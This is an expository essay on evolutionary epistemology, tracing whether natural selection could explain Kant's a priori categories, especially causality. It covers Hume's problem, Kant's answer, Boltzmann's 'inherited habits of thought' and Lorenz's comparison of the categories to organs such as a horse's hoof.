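# Evolutionary epistemology: could natural selection have shaped human reason and its a priori categories?

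## What Kant claimed and what natural selection explains

Evolutionary epistemology studies knowledge from the standpoint of evolutionary biology, treating perception, learning and reasoning as biological capacities that evolved. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the name in 1974 but refused to call himself the founder of a field that had been emerging for a hundred years.

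Part of the field is a reply to Immanuel Kant, who argued in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787) that people do not learn from experience that objects lie in space and time or that events have causes. He held that the mind brings these forms to experience and could have no experience without them. About a century later, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann answered that the laws of thought are inherited habits, and Campbell and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz later developed similar replies. If these replies are right, the forms belong to one species with a particular history and could be wrong.

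The claim that every event has a cause illustrates most of the argument. Nearly everyone believes it, but it is hard to explain how anyone could know it.

### Hume's problem

In *Sceptical Doubts Concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume divided everything people can reason about into two kinds. Relations of ideas are the truths of arithmetic and geometry, which nobody can deny without contradiction. Matters of fact can be denied without contradiction, so we can understand the thought that the sun will not rise tomorrow, however sure we are that it is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, the division leaves no middle ground, because the denial of a true statement either implies a contradiction or does not.

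In *Why a cause is always necessary*, a chapter of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that "every event has a cause" is not a relation of ideas. Because the idea of a thing beginning to exist is distinct from the idea of its having a cause, we can imagine an object absent at one moment and present at the next with nothing to produce it. This involves no contradiction, so reasoning from ideas alone cannot rule it out.

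Hume then rejected the proofs that other philosophers had offered. According to one, an uncaused thing would have to cause itself, and so exist before it existed. But anyone who denies that a thing has a cause also denies that it causes itself, so the proof assumes its conclusion. Another relied on the meaning of "effect", which implies a cause. Hume agreed that every effect has a cause, but replied that this does not show that every event is an effect, just as the fact that every husband has a wife does not show that every man is married.

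Experience, the only remaining source, doesn't provide enough to support the principle. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees two successive movements but no connection between them. To conclude that the next collision will go like the last thousand, the observer has to assume that the future will resemble the past, and any argument from past experience for that assumption already relies on it. Hume concluded in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts* that custom produces this expectation. After enough repetitions, the mind passes automatically from the first event to the second, and people mistake this felt transition for a necessity in the objects.

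The same chapter comes close to an evolutionary explanation, more than a century before Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Hume called the habit necessary to the subsistence of the species. He wrote that reason is too slow and too prone to error for so important a task, and appears too late to guide infants, so nature has implanted an instinct instead. He identified the instinct's function but offered no mechanism that could have produced it, only the "ordinary wisdom of nature". The instinct is also more modest than the principle that *every* event has a cause. An animal could expect like effects from like causes without ever supposing that principle.

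### Kant's answer

Kant agreed that the causal principle can be denied without contradiction. He did not agree that it must therefore come from experience, because experience cannot show that a principle is necessary or strictly universal, and he held that the causal principle is both. Induction shows only that a rule has had no exceptions so far, as with "all bodies are heavy". The causal principle allows no exceptions, and Kant gave "every alteration must have a cause" as an example of such a judgement in everyday thinking.

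Kant combined two distinctions to make room for it. A judgement is analytic if its predicate only states what is already contained in the concept of its subject, as in "all bodies are extended", and synthetic if the predicate adds something. It is a posteriori if it rests on experience and a priori if it does not. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic and a posteriori. "Everything that happens has a cause" is also synthetic, because the concept of a happening includes a preceding time but not a cause, yet it is a priori. Kant classed arithmetic and geometry as synthetic a priori too, a category missing from Hume's scheme, and he made the possibility of such judgements the central problem of his book.

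Kant's solution starts from two sources of knowledge, sensibility, through which objects are given to us, and the understanding, through which we think about them. Sensibility has two forms of intuition, space and time, in which anything we perceive must appear. Kant suggested that if we remove colour, hardness, weight and impenetrability from our idea of a body, we still cannot remove the space it filled. The understanding has twelve categories, which are basic concepts such as substance and cause.

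Kant's *Prolegomena* (1783) gives a clear example of how a category works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) follows it step by step. I notice that whenever the sun shines on a stone, the stone becomes warm. This describes only the order of my own perceptions. If I then claim that the sun *warms* the stone, I mean something that holds for everyone at all times, which requires me to think of the heat as following from the sunlight by a rule. The concept of cause supplies that rule. I could not have extracted the concept from my experience of objective events, because without it I would have had no such experience, only one perception after another. Hume had looked for causation within experience, whereas Kant made it a condition of having experience at all. It is a further question whether this succeeds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia article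 notes that scholars disagree even about what Kant's reply to Hume is.

Kant held that we know a priori that every event has some cause, but that people have to learn from experience that sunlight warms stones. An evolutionary account of the category of causality therefore does not need to explain how anyone could inherit knowledge of particular causes. Kant also held that the causal principle applies without exception to appearances, meaning things as we experience them, but does not apply to the thing-in-itself, the world as it is apart from how it appears to us. We can know nothing about the thing-in-itself. He used this restriction to defend free will, arguing that the same human will could be subject to causal law as an appearance and free as a thing in itself.

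### Three senses of "a priori"

Kant defined a priori knowledge as knowledge absolutely independent of all experience. "Independent" is ambiguous, and much of the dispute between Kantians and evolutionists comes from shifting between its meanings.

A belief or disposition is a priori in the inborn sense if an individual has it before any experience of its own. Whether "every event has a cause" qualifies is a question for biologists and psychologists. A principle is a priori in the constitutive sense if experience would be impossible without it. Kant tried to show this about the causal principle with his example of the sun warming a stone. A claim is a priori in the justificatory sense if someone can have good grounds for it without relying on observations, as a mathematician does for a theorem.

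A proposition can be a priori in the justificatory sense without being innate. Pythagoras's theorem is a priori in this sense, but no child is born knowing it. Matthias and Sabine Kuhle add in *Kants Lehre vom Apriori in ihrem Verhältnis zu Darwins Evolutionstheorie* (2003) that anyone who learns the premises can follow the proof, whether or not they are genetically related to its discoverer. Kant counted the proposition "every alteration has its cause" as a priori, even though he accepted that people can get the concept of alteration only from experience.

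Conversely, a chick might hatch with a tendency to treat every large shape overhead as a hawk. That tendency would precede all the chick's experience, but it would not be evidence that the next shape is a hawk. The same is true of the instinct Hume described, which he thought was natural and indispensable but could not be justified by reason.

The constitutive and justificatory senses are harder to separate, because Kant defended the causal principle by arguing that experience depends on it. But a form could be necessary for human experience without being necessary for every kind of experience. Kuhle and Kuhle argue that three-dimensional space may seem to us the only framework in which observation makes sense, but we cannot rule out that someone will find and use another.

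They conclude that Kant conflated two kinds of a priori. One depends on the physiology of organisms, so it is contingent and selection can change it. The other is absolutely necessary, but only within closed systems of explicit rules that people construct, such as a mathematical calculus. As evidence they cite the history of number. The Pythagoreans, who did arithmetic with pebbles, did not consider one a number and could not conceive of zero, so the concept of number can hardly have been a fixed part of the human mind. The proposal reconciles Kant with Darwin mostly by revising Kant. "Every event has a cause" becomes contingent and loses the necessity by which he had recognised it as a priori.

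### What natural selection needs

Darwin's theory explains how populations come to have useful traits without a designer. In his own example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more offspring, which also have long legs. In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals of a species differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. *Natural Selection* adds to the last condition that the trait must *cause* the difference in offspring, because otherwise the change may be drift, the effect of chance.

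The arithmetic is simple. If a type makes up a fraction *p* of the population, has fitness *w* (its rate of growth), and the average fitness is *w̄*, then its fraction in the next generation, in the equation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, is

*p′ = p × w / w̄*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of an ancestral population looks for a cause behind every sudden noise, and that children always take after their parents in this. Suppose also that the searchers leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 left by the rest. Average fitness is then 1.01, and the searchers' share rises from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent in one generation. If nothing else changes, they are a majority after 24 generations. The calculation doesn't include whether the causes they infer are real, so a separate argument is needed to establish whether a disposition that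 spreads in this way is also likely to be correct.

Natural selection does not reliably find the best available solution. Kuhle and Kuhle illustrate this with sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the gene variant S, beside a normal copy, protects against malaria, but two copies are lethal. S has nonetheless reached a frequency of 16 per cent in regions with much malaria. A third variant, C, protects without being lethal, but only in people who carry two copies. While C is rare, almost nobody has two copies, so selection barely favours it. An inherited form of thought could likewise have spread because it beat the rivals it actually faced, even if better ones were possible.

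Natural selection could have produced a disposition to expect causes without any ancestor discovering that events have them. It was enough that some ancestors happened to act as if events had causes and left more descendants. Genetic mutations are copying errors that arise regardless of what the organism needs, and what an individual learns dies with it unless it teaches others. An older theory, associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. On that theory, our ancestors repeatedly noticed that events had causes, formed a habit of expecting them, and passed the habit to their children, so that what Hume called custom accumulated over generations. The phrase "inherited habit" fits Lamarck's theory better than Darwin's, but a nineteenth-century author who used it may have had either mechanism in mind. The Internet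 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Darwin himself did not know how variation arose and often fell back on Lamarck to explain it.

Kant's evolutionary critics can reply that what is a priori in the development of the individual (ontogeny) is a posteriori in the history of the species (phylogeny). The expectation of causes, for example, precedes all of a child's experience but results from what happened to the child's ancestors. Strictly, this reply applies only to "a priori" in the sense of inborn. Kuhle and Kuhle object that it gives up the independence from experience that defined Kant's a priori.

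Inborn structures also need not be complete at birth. Genes and outside stimulation normally work together in development, and some cognitive structures need particular experience during a limited period in order to function. This brings biology closer to Kant, who also held that no knowledge precedes experience in time and rejected ready-made inborn categories. Kuhle and Kuhle find a counterpart of his causal principle in salamanders that catch prey with a projectile tongue. These animals combine sense impressions into objects and separate changes caused by their own movements from changes in their surroundings, and their neural connections need sensory input to take shape. The similarity is only partial, because although telling the two kinds of change apart is part of what Kant wanted the category of cause to do, nothing in the salamander's behaviour requires it to hold that every event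 has a cause, still less that exceptions are impossible.

### Two programmes with one name

In 1986 the philosopher Michael Bradie distinguished two projects that are both called "evolutionary epistemology". The first studies the evolution of cognitive mechanisms (brains, senses and inherited ways of processing sensory information). The second studies the growth of knowledge, above all of scientific theories, as a process of trial and selection in which ideas compete roughly as organisms do. Karl Popper and Stephen Toulmin are among the best-known writers on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either project could fail without the other failing. Natural selection could have built the human brain even if science grows in some quite different way. Theories could also spread by selection among minds whose basic forms were by-products of something else.

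The dispute about Kant belongs to the first programme and shares its problems. Brains and sense organs leave a sparse fossil record, and it is often hard to establish whether a trait is an adaptation, or what it is an adaptation for. Philosophers also disagree about what success would prove. Some hold that a causal history of our beliefs cannot show whether they are justified, while others want such histories to replace the traditional theory of knowledge. Campbell seems to have thought that causal histories and the traditional theory were complementary, with biology describing how we know and philosophy dealing with justification.

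Did natural selection, acting on heritable differences in how our ancestors perceived and reasoned, produce the forms that Kant called a priori, including the disposition to treat every event as having a cause? If it did, can "every event has a cause" still be a condition of all experience that holds without exception, or is it a fallible guess that has so far served our species well?

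## Boltzmann: the laws of thought as inherited habits

Charles Darwin recorded an early form of the idea in 1838, two decades before he published his theory. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that people have ideas they could not have got from experience and must remember from before birth. Darwin commented in a private notebook, "read monkeys for preexistence". In the 1850s the English philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the idea into a theory that what is a priori for the individual is something the race has learned and passed on through inherited changes in the nervous system.

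Boltzmann was a physicist who explained the behaviour of gases by the statistics of moving atoms. He spent much of his career defending atomic theory against colleagues who thought physics could do without atoms. One was the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, whose philosophy teaching in Vienna Boltzmann took over in 1903.

Many physicists of the time were hostile to Darwin's theory. Pulte, in *Darwin's Relevance for Nineteenth-Century Physics and Physicists*, describes how leading British physicists attacked it for relying on chance variation and failing to predict new facts. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, also argued that the Earth was too young for natural selection to have produced today's species. German-speaking physicists were more welcoming. Hermann von Helmholtz valued the theory because it explained purposeful structures by a blind law of nature, and Mach was the first in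 the exact sciences to apply the idea of development to knowledge. Pulte thinks that Boltzmann most likely became a supporter through Mach. Boltzmann was enthusiastic, and predicted that people would one day call the nineteenth century the century of Darwin.

### Thoughts as pictures of things

Boltzmann's evolutionary argument depends on an account of what thoughts are, which he set out in an 1897 essay. If a child reaches for a flame, it feels pain, and if it keeps its hand back, nothing happens. Both sequences leave impressions in memory, and the next time the child sees a flame, these impressions make it expect pain and hold back. Boltzmann called such impressions pictures (in German, *Bilder*). The child expects the same result from any new flame that shares some feature with the earlier ones. When an expectation fails, the child is surprised and its picture changes. Boltzmann thought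 that concepts, experiments and scientific theories were more complicated products of the same process. A perfect picture of the world would contain a sign for each of our sensations, and a rule for predicting from these signs what we will sense next and how that depends on what we do.

A picture in this sense does not have to look like what it represents. In *Boltzmann's Concept of Reality*, Ribeiro and Videira quote a 1902 encyclopaedia article in which Boltzmann compared the relation between thoughts and things to that between language and writing. He wrote that any resemblance lies mainly in "the nature of the connexion". For example, letters do not resemble sounds, but their order follows the order of the sounds.

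Two different pictures of the same things can therefore be equally good. In lectures at Clark University in 1899, Boltzmann compared two pictures of mechanics. The physicist Heinrich Hertz's picture has no forces. Constraints link points that have mass, and the points follow the straightest path the constraints allow. In Boltzmann's own picture, any two points at a distance *r* accelerate each other along the line between them by an amount *f(r)*. The ratio of the two accelerations fixes the ratio of the masses, and a point's total acceleration is the vector sum of the accelerations it receives. The function *f* stays unspecified until someone compares the picture with observed motions.

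Boltzmann admitted that Hertz's principles were simpler and less arbitrary than his own. But Hertz's picture needed invented mechanisms to represent even the collision of two elastic balls, while the traditional picture handled it easily. Boltzmann saw no sense in asking which picture showed what matter and force really are.

Boltzmann's 1897 essay describes the brain as an organ for producing pictures. Natural selection brought it to an unusual degree of perfection in humans because the pictures help to preserve the species, just as it made the giraffe's neck and the stork's bill unusually long.

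Boltzmann's *力学の諸原理について* (2012), Hajime Inaba's Japanese translation of the lecture that opened his Leipzig course in November 1900, explains why other animals can manage with simpler mental abilities than humans have. An animal that has only a few things to do, in much the same circumstances each time, does best with an inborn drive, like a bird that builds its nest without being taught. In complicated and changing circumstances, an animal does better if it can form inner pictures, collect experience and act on it.

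### Laws of thought with a history

Hertz had required every scientific picture to obey the laws of thought. At Clark, Boltzmann accepted this only with reservations. He agreed that the mind must contribute many such laws, because without them people could not fix their experience in pictures or make use of it. He also thought that almost all the laws were innate, but that upbringing, education and experience modify them, so they differ slightly between a child, an uneducated adult and a scholar. In his view, they began with the experience of the earliest humans and gradually took their present form.

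Boltzmann's example was the antipodes, the people on the far side of the globe. Some children and uneducated people are convinced they can feel which way is down at every point in space, and they conclude that antipodes are impossible. If such people wrote books on logic, Boltzmann said, they would very likely include this as a self-evident law of thought. He therefore replaced Hertz's requirement with a two-stage test. Physicists may first check a picture against the laws of thought that experience has constantly confirmed, but the final decision depends on whether the picture represents experience simply and appropriately. The result also tests the laws.

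Boltzmann applied the term "laws of thought" to any way of linking ideas that feels self-evident, including the assumption that "down" is the same direction everywhere. Logicians usually reserve the term for principles such as the rule that a statement and its denial cannot both be true.

Boltzmann was just as suspicious of what seemed obvious in mathematics. Physicists had thought it clear a priori that a moving body has a definite velocity at each instant, and mathematicians had generally believed that every continuous function has a derivative, or slope. Karl Weierstrass then disproved the mathematicians' belief by constructing a continuous function that has no slope at any point. But his proof, like any proof, relied on laws of thought in the logicians' narrower sense.

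Boltzmann's treatment of causality at Clark was closer to Kant's. He called the principle that circumstances determine how bodies move a precondition of any scientific insight. If bodies moved at random, we could watch them with curiosity but could not investigate them. But he added that the principle is too vague to use, because the circumstances of any motion strictly include the whole universe, which is never in the same state twice. Physicists have to assume instead that the same motion occurs whenever a body's immediate surroundings are the same, and only experience can teach them what to count as surroundings. For a falling stone, they must include the Earth but can leave out the Moon and the stars. In a note to the 1897 essay, he had gone further, writing that we are free to call the law of causality either a precondition of all experience or itself an experience that accompanies every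 other.

In Leipzig a year later, Boltzmann described how the laws of thought became fixed. The connections between people's ideas gradually came to match the connections between things. People gave up rules that conflicted with experience and held firmly to those that always led to correct results. Their descendants inherited these rules so consistently that people came to regard the rules as axioms. He warned that even rules of logic can mislead us, and that we are less likely to notice because the subject is so abstract and seems so transparent. Looking for causes is the basis of all knowledge when people do it properly, but he pointed out that the same habit produces everyday superstition when they connect a chance event with something unrelated.

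### Contradictions in philosophy

Boltzmann had a professional interest in limiting the authority of these laws. He spoke at a scientific congress in St. Louis in 1904 about statistical mechanics, which in his version treats matter as made of atoms. Kant had included the divisibility of matter among his antinomies, questions on which reason seems able to prove two opposite answers. It seems that matter must be infinitely divisible, and also that it cannot be. Kant thought reason falls into such conflicts when it goes beyond possible experience.

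Boltzmann thought philosophers trusted the laws of thought too much. He argued that what we experience cannot contradict itself, so any contradiction must come from how we have arranged our concepts. When a contradiction persists, we should therefore test and alter the laws of thought rather than expect nature to fit them. He compared philosophers who did otherwise to someone who sets out on a mountain hike in a robe with so many long folds that he trips while still on the plain.

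Boltzmann compared the laws of thought to bodily organs. He agreed that we could have no experience unless certain ways of linking perceptions were innate, and that in this sense they are a priori. But he argued that they evolved, as the eye, the ear and the heart did. Each of these organs is well suited to its task because evolution removed whatever was unsuitable, though the eye is not perfect. The laws of thought evolved to meet practical needs, so it isn't surprising that they work better in experimental research than in abstract philosophy.

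Boltzmann also described how such organs of thought fail, which he called overshooting the mark. A way of acting that is appropriate in most cases can become so habitual that a creature can't give it up when it stops being appropriate. Boltzmann regarded questions that seem to lie beyond the limits of human knowledge as illusions, not as questions with answers that our minds are too weak to find.

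### The argument of 1905

Boltzmann gave the fullest version in a lecture on Arthur Schopenhauer to the Vienna Philosophical Society in January 1905. Before turning to evolution, he attacked Schopenhauer's claim that the conservation of matter is certain a priori. Experiments by the chemist Hans Landolt had at first seemed to contradict the law. Boltzmann expected it to survive, but he was interested in whether an experiment could refute it at all, or whether logic could determine where the pointer on Landolt's scales must move.

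Schopenhauer argued that without the law of conservation of matter nobody could have formed the concept of matter, since by "matter" we mean what persists. Boltzmann replied that this does not rule out exceptions. If Landolt had found one, we would have changed our idea of matter and said that it generally persists but varies in certain isolated cases.

This answers Kant better than anything in the lecture that mentions him by name. The same reply applies to his argument that experience depends on the causal principle. Perhaps experience is possible only if most events follow rules, but that doesn't mean every event must. A defender of Kant would have to show that a single uncaused event would make experience impossible, not just that a world without any regularity would.

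Boltzmann argued that people communicate in words and think by silently rehearsing words together with memory pictures. Some ways of combining words and pictures let them act on the world with the results they intended, and get others to do the same. These methods improved, became habitual and then hereditary, and eventually turned into fixed laws of thought. We can call these laws a priori because each individual now has them from the start. Boltzmann said Kant committed a "logical howler" by inferring that they are infallible.

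Boltzmann thought Darwin's theory also explains why people make this mistake. Incorrect rules dropped out and reliable ones became hereditary. These inherited rules seemed so infallible that people thought experience itself had to conform to them.

Boltzmann was right to reject this inference, but Kant did not make it. Kant's argument for the causal principle did not depend on the principle being inborn.

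The rest of the lecture applies the idea of overshooting. Babies have to suck to stay alive, and the instinct is so strong that a child later goes on sucking at an empty rubber teat. Similarly, we are so used to asking for causes that we ask what causes the law of cause and effect to hold, or why the world exists at all. We are also used to judging whether things are valuable, by which Boltzmann meant whether they promote life. When we ask whether life itself has value, we are therefore asking whether life promotes life, which makes no sense. Recognising this does not remove the urge to ask, because the habit is stronger than the insight, just as an optical illusion persists after someone has explained it. Boltzmann compared the urge to the nausea of a migraine that continues when the stomach is empty.

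Explaining why a question torments people does not show that the question is empty, since the same inherited curiosity produced questions that physicists have answered. Boltzmann needed a separate argument for each case. His argument about the value of life depends on his definition of "valuable", which someone who doubts that life is worth living has no reason to accept. On causality, he had argued in St. Louis that we can sensibly ask only whether a phenomenon is always linked with a definite group of others. He treated necessary connection as nothing more than constant connection. This is close to Hume's view, so it assumes an answer to the question Kant and Hume disagreed on.

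### Practical success and truth

Boltzmann defined truth in his 1905 lecture: "What leads us to correct deeds is true." He added that only inferences that lead to practical success are correct, and he called technology's achievements logical proofs.

If truth is practical success, it is easy to show that selection has made our laws of thought largely true, but this would mean only that selection has made them largely useful. The sociologist Georg Simmel had already proposed in 1895 that usefulness is the origin of truth. If truth is instead agreement with a world that exists whether or not anyone thinks about it, Boltzmann would also have to show that habits of thought guide action well because they agree with that world.

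Boltzmann often wrote as if an external world exists. In the 1897 essay, he thought it quite possible that planets of other suns have splendid landscapes that no living being has ever perceived. He also objected that anyone who reduces matter to relations between human sensations has to treat the pyramids of Egypt as relations between the sensations of people living thousands of years apart. In a lecture in Vienna in 1902, he joked that he had once been tempted by solipsism, the view that the world is a product of one's own imagination. He said it had led him to act wrongly and caused him harm, and that he was delighted to take this as proof that the external world exists.

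Yet he gave practical reasons even for this belief. He argued that it is more appropriate to say that matter exists than to deny it, and he thought it absurd to try to prove either claim.

Scholars disagree about how much of a realist this leaves Boltzmann. Ribeiro and Videira think he was a realist who believed that theories correspond to nature only weakly. On their reading, a theory is a picture that captures some of what happens in nature, and other theories can picture the same events. Inaba, in the introduction to his translation of Boltzmann, says instead that when Boltzmann called something real he was talking about a picture, never about a thing in the external world, and that his dispute with Mach was therefore about whether atoms were an effective picture.

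The comparison with writing offers a way to combine the two sides of his view. If pictures only have to match the connections between things, then practical success is some evidence that they do. A child who always knows when a flame will hurt has learned something correct about the order of events. That knowledge is more than a convenient fiction, even though it is not knowledge of the thing-in-itself.

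However, it doesn't justify everything Boltzmann counted as success. He also said that if a system of ethics caused the tribe that followed it to decline, this would refute the system. But people can die from acting on a true belief and do well with a false one, so a group's survival is much weaker evidence of truth than a prediction that comes true.

Boltzmann gave a better standard in his 1902 lecture. He argued that someone who can work a machine only while it runs normally does not understand it, because understanding it means knowing what to do when something breaks or an unforeseen disturbance occurs. Our ancestors tested the laws of thought mostly in the situations that made up their lives, which were the equivalent of the machine's normal operation. This would explain why the laws are reliable in those situations and why we cannot assume that they are reliable elsewhere.

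### Inherited habits and natural selection

Boltzmann presented his account as an application of Darwin's theory, but much of his wording suggests that people inherit what their ancestors learned. He says that people "gradually become accustomed" to certain combinations of words, and that thousands of years of the species' experience make the laws of thought innate. Inaba, citing the historian John Blackmore, warns in his introduction to Boltzmann that this understanding of evolution is Lamarckian and not faithful to Darwin.

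Pulte shows that Mach, like Boltzmann, believed that the knowledge individuals accumulate is biologically inscribed and passes to their descendants. Mach knew that the biologist August Weismann had rejected the inheritance of acquired characteristics, but still maintained that an individual's life could influence its descendants. Near the end of his life, he judged Lamarck to have had the more astute mind.

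Boltzmann also gave explanations that look properly Darwinian. In the Schopenhauer lecture he suggested how a taste for alcohol could have spread. Countless ancestors must have died from drinking bad water, so those who preferred fruit juice had an advantage. Fresh juice could also contain bacteria, so those who preferred fermented juice did better still, even if no one learned that it was safer.

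The laws of thought could have spread in the same way, through chance differences in how readily our ancestors connected one idea with another. The comparison with the eye still holds in this version, which may also explain overshooting better than inherited habit does. If parents passed on what they learned, philosophers who saw through a useless question should have had children who felt less need to ask it. Selection would leave a tendency in place as long as it helped survival and reproduction more than it harmed them, even if it also led philosophers to ask useless questions.

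Selection alone can't support Boltzmann's claim that only what is certain became hereditary and that what was incorrect dropped out. This might be true if inheritance were Lamarckian, with individuals testing their rules against experience and passing on what they learned. But selection removes a false rule only if the rule reduces the number of offspring, and it can preserve one that happens to increase them. Without Lamarckian inheritance, there is less reason to trust the laws of thought. This strengthens Boltzmann's case that they are fallible, but weakens his explanation of why they are mostly right.

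Some of the changes he mentioned were also too fast for natural selection. He thought that the Greeks, the medieval scholastics and his own contemporaries had different mentalities. He claimed that people in Columbus's time still found antipodes inconceivable, whereas educated people in 1905 could barely understand why. The history is doubtful, since Aristotle had already argued that the Earth is a sphere. Even if it were correct, teaching would explain the change far more simply than selection, since only about sixteen generations separated Columbus from Boltzmann and there is no reason to think that people who believed in antipodes had more children.

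### From fallible to changeable

When Boltzmann succeeded Mach in Vienna, he praised Mach for seeing that no theory is absolutely true and hardly any is absolutely false. Theories gradually improve, as organisms do in Darwin's theory, because attacks on them remove what is unsuitable. This is the selection of ideas by criticism, the second of the programmes that Bradie distinguished. Boltzmann's account of the laws of thought belongs to the first, the evolution of the brain. He moved between the two without saying so, and so he easily went from claiming that our laws of thought are fallible to claiming that they can change.

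Even if a law of thought is unreliable in some situations, that does not mean that anyone can get rid of it. The human eye has a blind spot, and knowing about it does not remove it. Boltzmann's own comparison with optical illusions suggests the same, since people can learn not to trust an illusion but still see it.

Ribeiro and Videira nevertheless attribute a very strong view to him. They reason that the brain is a physical structure subject to evolution, so reason must evolve by natural selection. Kant's a priori categories therefore "can, and will, change with time". Boltzmann's texts give good support to the claim that the categories can change. At Clark he said that we cannot know whether the laws of thought might change somewhat in future. In St. Louis he called on people to rearrange inherited ideas consciously, and pointed out that countless deliberate inventions had joined the inherited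 ones of the roller, the cart and the plough. In 1905 he said that we must change all laws of thought so that they lead to consistent results and agree with experience.

"Will" has much less support. Boltzmann's statement at Clark is about what we cannot rule out, and his later ones are about what we should do. In 1905 he hoped the urge to overshoot would gradually disappear, but he claimed only that history seemed to show this was not absolutely impossible, and he presumed people would never fully achieve the ideal.

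Ribeiro and Videira quote the passage that sounds most like a prediction. Boltzmann said in St. Louis that not everything will fit our categories, and that any arrangement of them will always be variable and adapted to current needs. His example was the division of physics into theoretical and experimental branches, which he did not expect to last forever. His "categories" here therefore seem to include any scheme for classifying things. A new division of physics would not mean that people had stopped thinking in terms of cause and substance.

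Natural selection can also keep a trait stable by removing departures from it. If the habit of looking for causes is as useful as Boltzmann believed, selection would be more likely to preserve it than replace it. Mach reached a conclusion similar to the one Ribeiro and Videira find in Boltzmann. According to Pulte, Mach thought physicists could learn from biology that their assumptions about space, time and causality had developed historically and could therefore change, but not what the change would look like.

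Boltzmann also left at least one law of thought unrevised. He wanted to revise any rule that led to contradictory results, such as that matter both is and is not infinitely divisible. His model was algebra, where mathematicians had defined operations with negative and fractional numbers so that the rules for positive whole numbers still held without inconsistency. This method can change almost any concept, but it always relies on the principle that contradictions are unacceptable, and he never explained how experience could count against that principle.

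His best example of change was geometry. In his Vienna lectures on natural philosophy, which he gave from 1903 until shortly before his death, he defended non-Euclidean geometry and argued against Kant's fixed categories and his account of space. He said in 1905 that most people still believed the angles of a triangle must add up to 180 degrees, but some had come to see this as a habit of thought from which they could free themselves. They had done so by studying mathematics, within a single lifetime and without any change in their inherited brains. Their studies changed which geometries they were prepared to consider possible, but nothing in his example suggests that they began to see the space around them differently.

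## Lorenz and Campbell: categories as organs fitted to the world

Boltzmann often wrote as if people inherit what their ancestors learned, and he never explained why habits of thought that guide action well should agree with a world outside the mind. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who helped found the comparative study of animal behaviour, thought one comparison could deal with both problems. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), he argued that space, time and causality fit the world as a horse's hoof fits the ground. The paper appeared during the Second World War. Lorenz had joined the Nazi Party in 1938 and served as an army doctor from 1941, according to Rush's *Konrad Lorenz y lo a priori kantiano*.

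### Hooves and fins

Lorenz regarded our forms of intuition and categories as the functioning of an organ, the central nervous system. He held that they are a priori for each of us but owe their form to our ancestors' dealings with the real world. In the same way, a foal's hoof suits the steppe before the foal is born, and a fish's fins suit water before the fish hatches. These structures precede the individual's experience and also make it possible, because a fish without fins could hardly begin to deal with water. Over many generations, the properties of water determined which fins worked, but the fins did not give water those properties.

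Lorenz rejected the Lamarckian version of this idea, although he agreed that inborn reactions look like the stored experience of a species. Natural selection can fit thought to things, as it fits fins to water. In Lorenz's view, Kant and Hume both overlooked this kind of fit because they assumed that thought could come to match things only by abstraction from experience.

Lorenz also objected that on Kant's view a human being is no closer to the thing-in-itself than an amoeba. He thought the distance differs between species and that biologists can investigate it. A Kantian will reply that hooves, steppes and amoebas are all things as they appear to us. Lorenz compared philosophers who study pure reason without asking what it is for to someone who writes a theory of the Leica camera without looking at any photographs. The camera exists before its pictures and determines their form, but its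 construction makes sense only to someone who knows that it takes pictures of things.

A hoof fits the steppe without resembling it. Someone who had only the hoof could infer that its owner walked on firm ground, but not that the ground was green. Other kinds of feet work there too, and an ostrich runs across similar country with two toes on each foot. We can therefore learn from this fit which features of the ground mattered to the animals walking on it, but not how else a foot might have dealt with them. Lorenz accepted this limit. He compared our image of the world to a simplified model that fits well enough for practical purposes but never exactly.

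The case for truth is stronger for space and causality than for most inborn dispositions, because we use them for so many different things. A baby's sucking reflex has to work in only one situation, whereas we rely on the same sense of space to find the way home, catch a falling cup, throw a stone and squeeze through a gap. A mistake about distances that helped with throwing would probably make it harder to squeeze through the gap. It is hard to see how one representation could serve all these tasks unless it captured something of how things are arranged. This supports the general thesis, described by Abner Shimony in *Perception from an Evolutionary Point of View* (1971), that selection usually favours better recognition of the objective features of an animal's surroundings.

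### Inherited working hypotheses

Lorenz called the forms of thought "inherited working hypotheses". They had proved useful over millions of years, but only for survival, and he thought they were already failing in atomic physics. He compared them to a newspaper photograph, which looks satisfactory at a normal distance but breaks up into printed dots under a magnifying glass.

Lorenz illustrated the idea with cross-stitch embroidery, which represents round flowers and animals in small squares. The square shapes come from the embroidery, but if one square sticks out from a straight edge, something in the original must stick out there too, or the embroiderer would not have filled that square. Nobody can tell from the embroidery whether the projection fills the whole square or only part of it. That would take a finer grid, and even the finest grid available leaves the same uncertainty about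 its own squares.

Lorenz concluded that every detail our minds reproduce corresponds to a real attribute of things. This does not follow from the example, since the square corners are also details of the picture. We need a way to tell which features of our experience come from the world and which come from the grid, and we cannot check by observing the world independently of our own minds.

Lorenz's solution was to compare different kinds of apparatus, which he illustrated with microscopes. When a pattern is too fine for a lens, the lens shows a uniform brown. Someone with only one microscope might think brown was the colour of certain objects. If a weaker lens shows brown where that microscope shows a pattern, its owner has reason to suspect that the remaining brown patches are also patterns too fine to see. We have no stronger mind with which to examine our own, but we can study the minds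 of simpler animals and ask whether we have similar limits.

Lorenz applied the same idea, less successfully, to arithmetic. He compared counting to a dredger that measures soil by the scoop. No two scoops hold exactly the same amount, so he thought that "two plus two equals four" is exactly true only while the machine runs empty and counts its own scoops. "Two million plus two million" would apply to real things more accurately, because the differences average out. He also imagined a creature that judged quantity by intensity, as we might judge the amount of water in a rubber balloon by how tight it feels. Such a creature would have no concept of "one" and would reject the equation "two plus two equals four."

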